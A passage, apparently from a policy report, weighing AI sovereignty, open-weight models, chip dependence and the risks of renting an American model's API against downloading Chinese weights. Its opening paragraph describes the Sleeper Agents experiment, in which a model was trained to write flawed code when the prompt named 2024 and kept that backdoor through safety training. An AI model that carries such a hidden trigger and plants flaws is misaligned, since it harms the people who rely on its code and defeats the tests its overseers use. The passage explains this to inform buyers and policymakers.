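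A developer could also hide a behaviour on purpose. In a 2024 experiment called *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with planted flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and an ordinary test would miss it unless the tester happened to use the right trigger. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has done this. The House committees are right that ordinary tests may miss such differences, but that is true of any model whose training outsiders can't inspect. Buyers can protect themselves by reviewing code whichever model wrote it.

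### Testing the sovereignty argument

Politicians who talk about AI sovereignty usually mean that a country should control the AI its ministries, hospitals and companies depend on. Open weights seem to offer this cheaply. The argument is that a country with its own copy of a model cannot lose access to it, can adapt it to local needs and does not have to obey a foreign supplier.

A government with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it if access to foreign models is cut off. The order that took Fable 5 offline for foreigners would not have affected a model already on servers in Seoul or Paris. Running such a model is also affordable. Suppose a million officials each use 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for coding agents, one server with eight B300 chips could handle 1.4 billion tokens in that time, so the government would need about 72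 servers. Renting them at the high prices of November 2026 would cost roughly $55 million a year, not including staff and spares.

However, having a copy of one model doesn't guarantee a government access to the next. China's draft controls could delay the next model's release, and Moonshot or Meta could decide to keep it private. The old model would still do the same work, which may be enough for translating letters or sorting tax forms. But Mozilla estimated that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, if a country had to keep the same model for a year, the best closed models' lead over it in task length would grow by a factor of about 4.5.

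A country that runs open-weight models still depends on foreign chips. Nearly all the servers that run the largest models use chips that American companies design and Taiwan's TSMC makes. The US rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for five more countries (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). K3 also runs on chips from Huawei and Alibaba (Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*), but a country that buys those depends on Chinese suppliers instead. Losing access to chips takes effect more slowly than losing an API, because a government that loses its licence can keep using the machines it has for several years, while an API customer may lose the model within hours.

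A country can do most about its skills. It needs people who can install a model, test it for planted flaws, retrain it in the local language and judge when to replace it. Switzerland's Apertus and Sarvam's models are too weak to replace Claude or K3 at difficult work, but the people who built them can do all of those jobs. Developing these skills may be a better reason to pay for a national model than the model itself.

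### An ally's API or a rival's weights

A European ministry that wants a stronger model than Mistral's can rent one from an American company or download one from a Chinese developer. The American service is better and improves without any effort from the ministry, which can also sue the provider. But the US government can cut off access, as foreign customers learned in June 2026, and American courts can demand data from an American provider. The Chinese weights expose no data and nobody can withdraw them, but they may contain censorship or flaws that the ministry has to find itself.

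Which dependence is worse depends on what the model is used for. For an ambulance service that could not function for a day without its model, a sudden cutoff is a greater risk than a biased account of Chinese history. A school system or a public broadcaster might worry more about the bias. For software that controls a power grid, hidden flaws matter as much as cutoffs, and a weaker model whose data and code are public may be the safest choice.

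Some of America's partners have already chosen Chinese open-weight models. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme used Alibaba's Qwen instead of Meta's Llama as the base for a new version of its model for South-East Asian languages. American or European open-weight models would let governments avoid relying on either an API or China, but by late November 2026 none had come close to K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index.

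The United States may also make Chinese models more expensive for companies in allied countries to use. If section 1651 becomes law, a Korean or French company that has built a fine-tuned Qwen into its software could not sell that software to the Pentagon. To make that sale, it would have to maintain a second version on a different model or choose a base model that American procurement rules allow.
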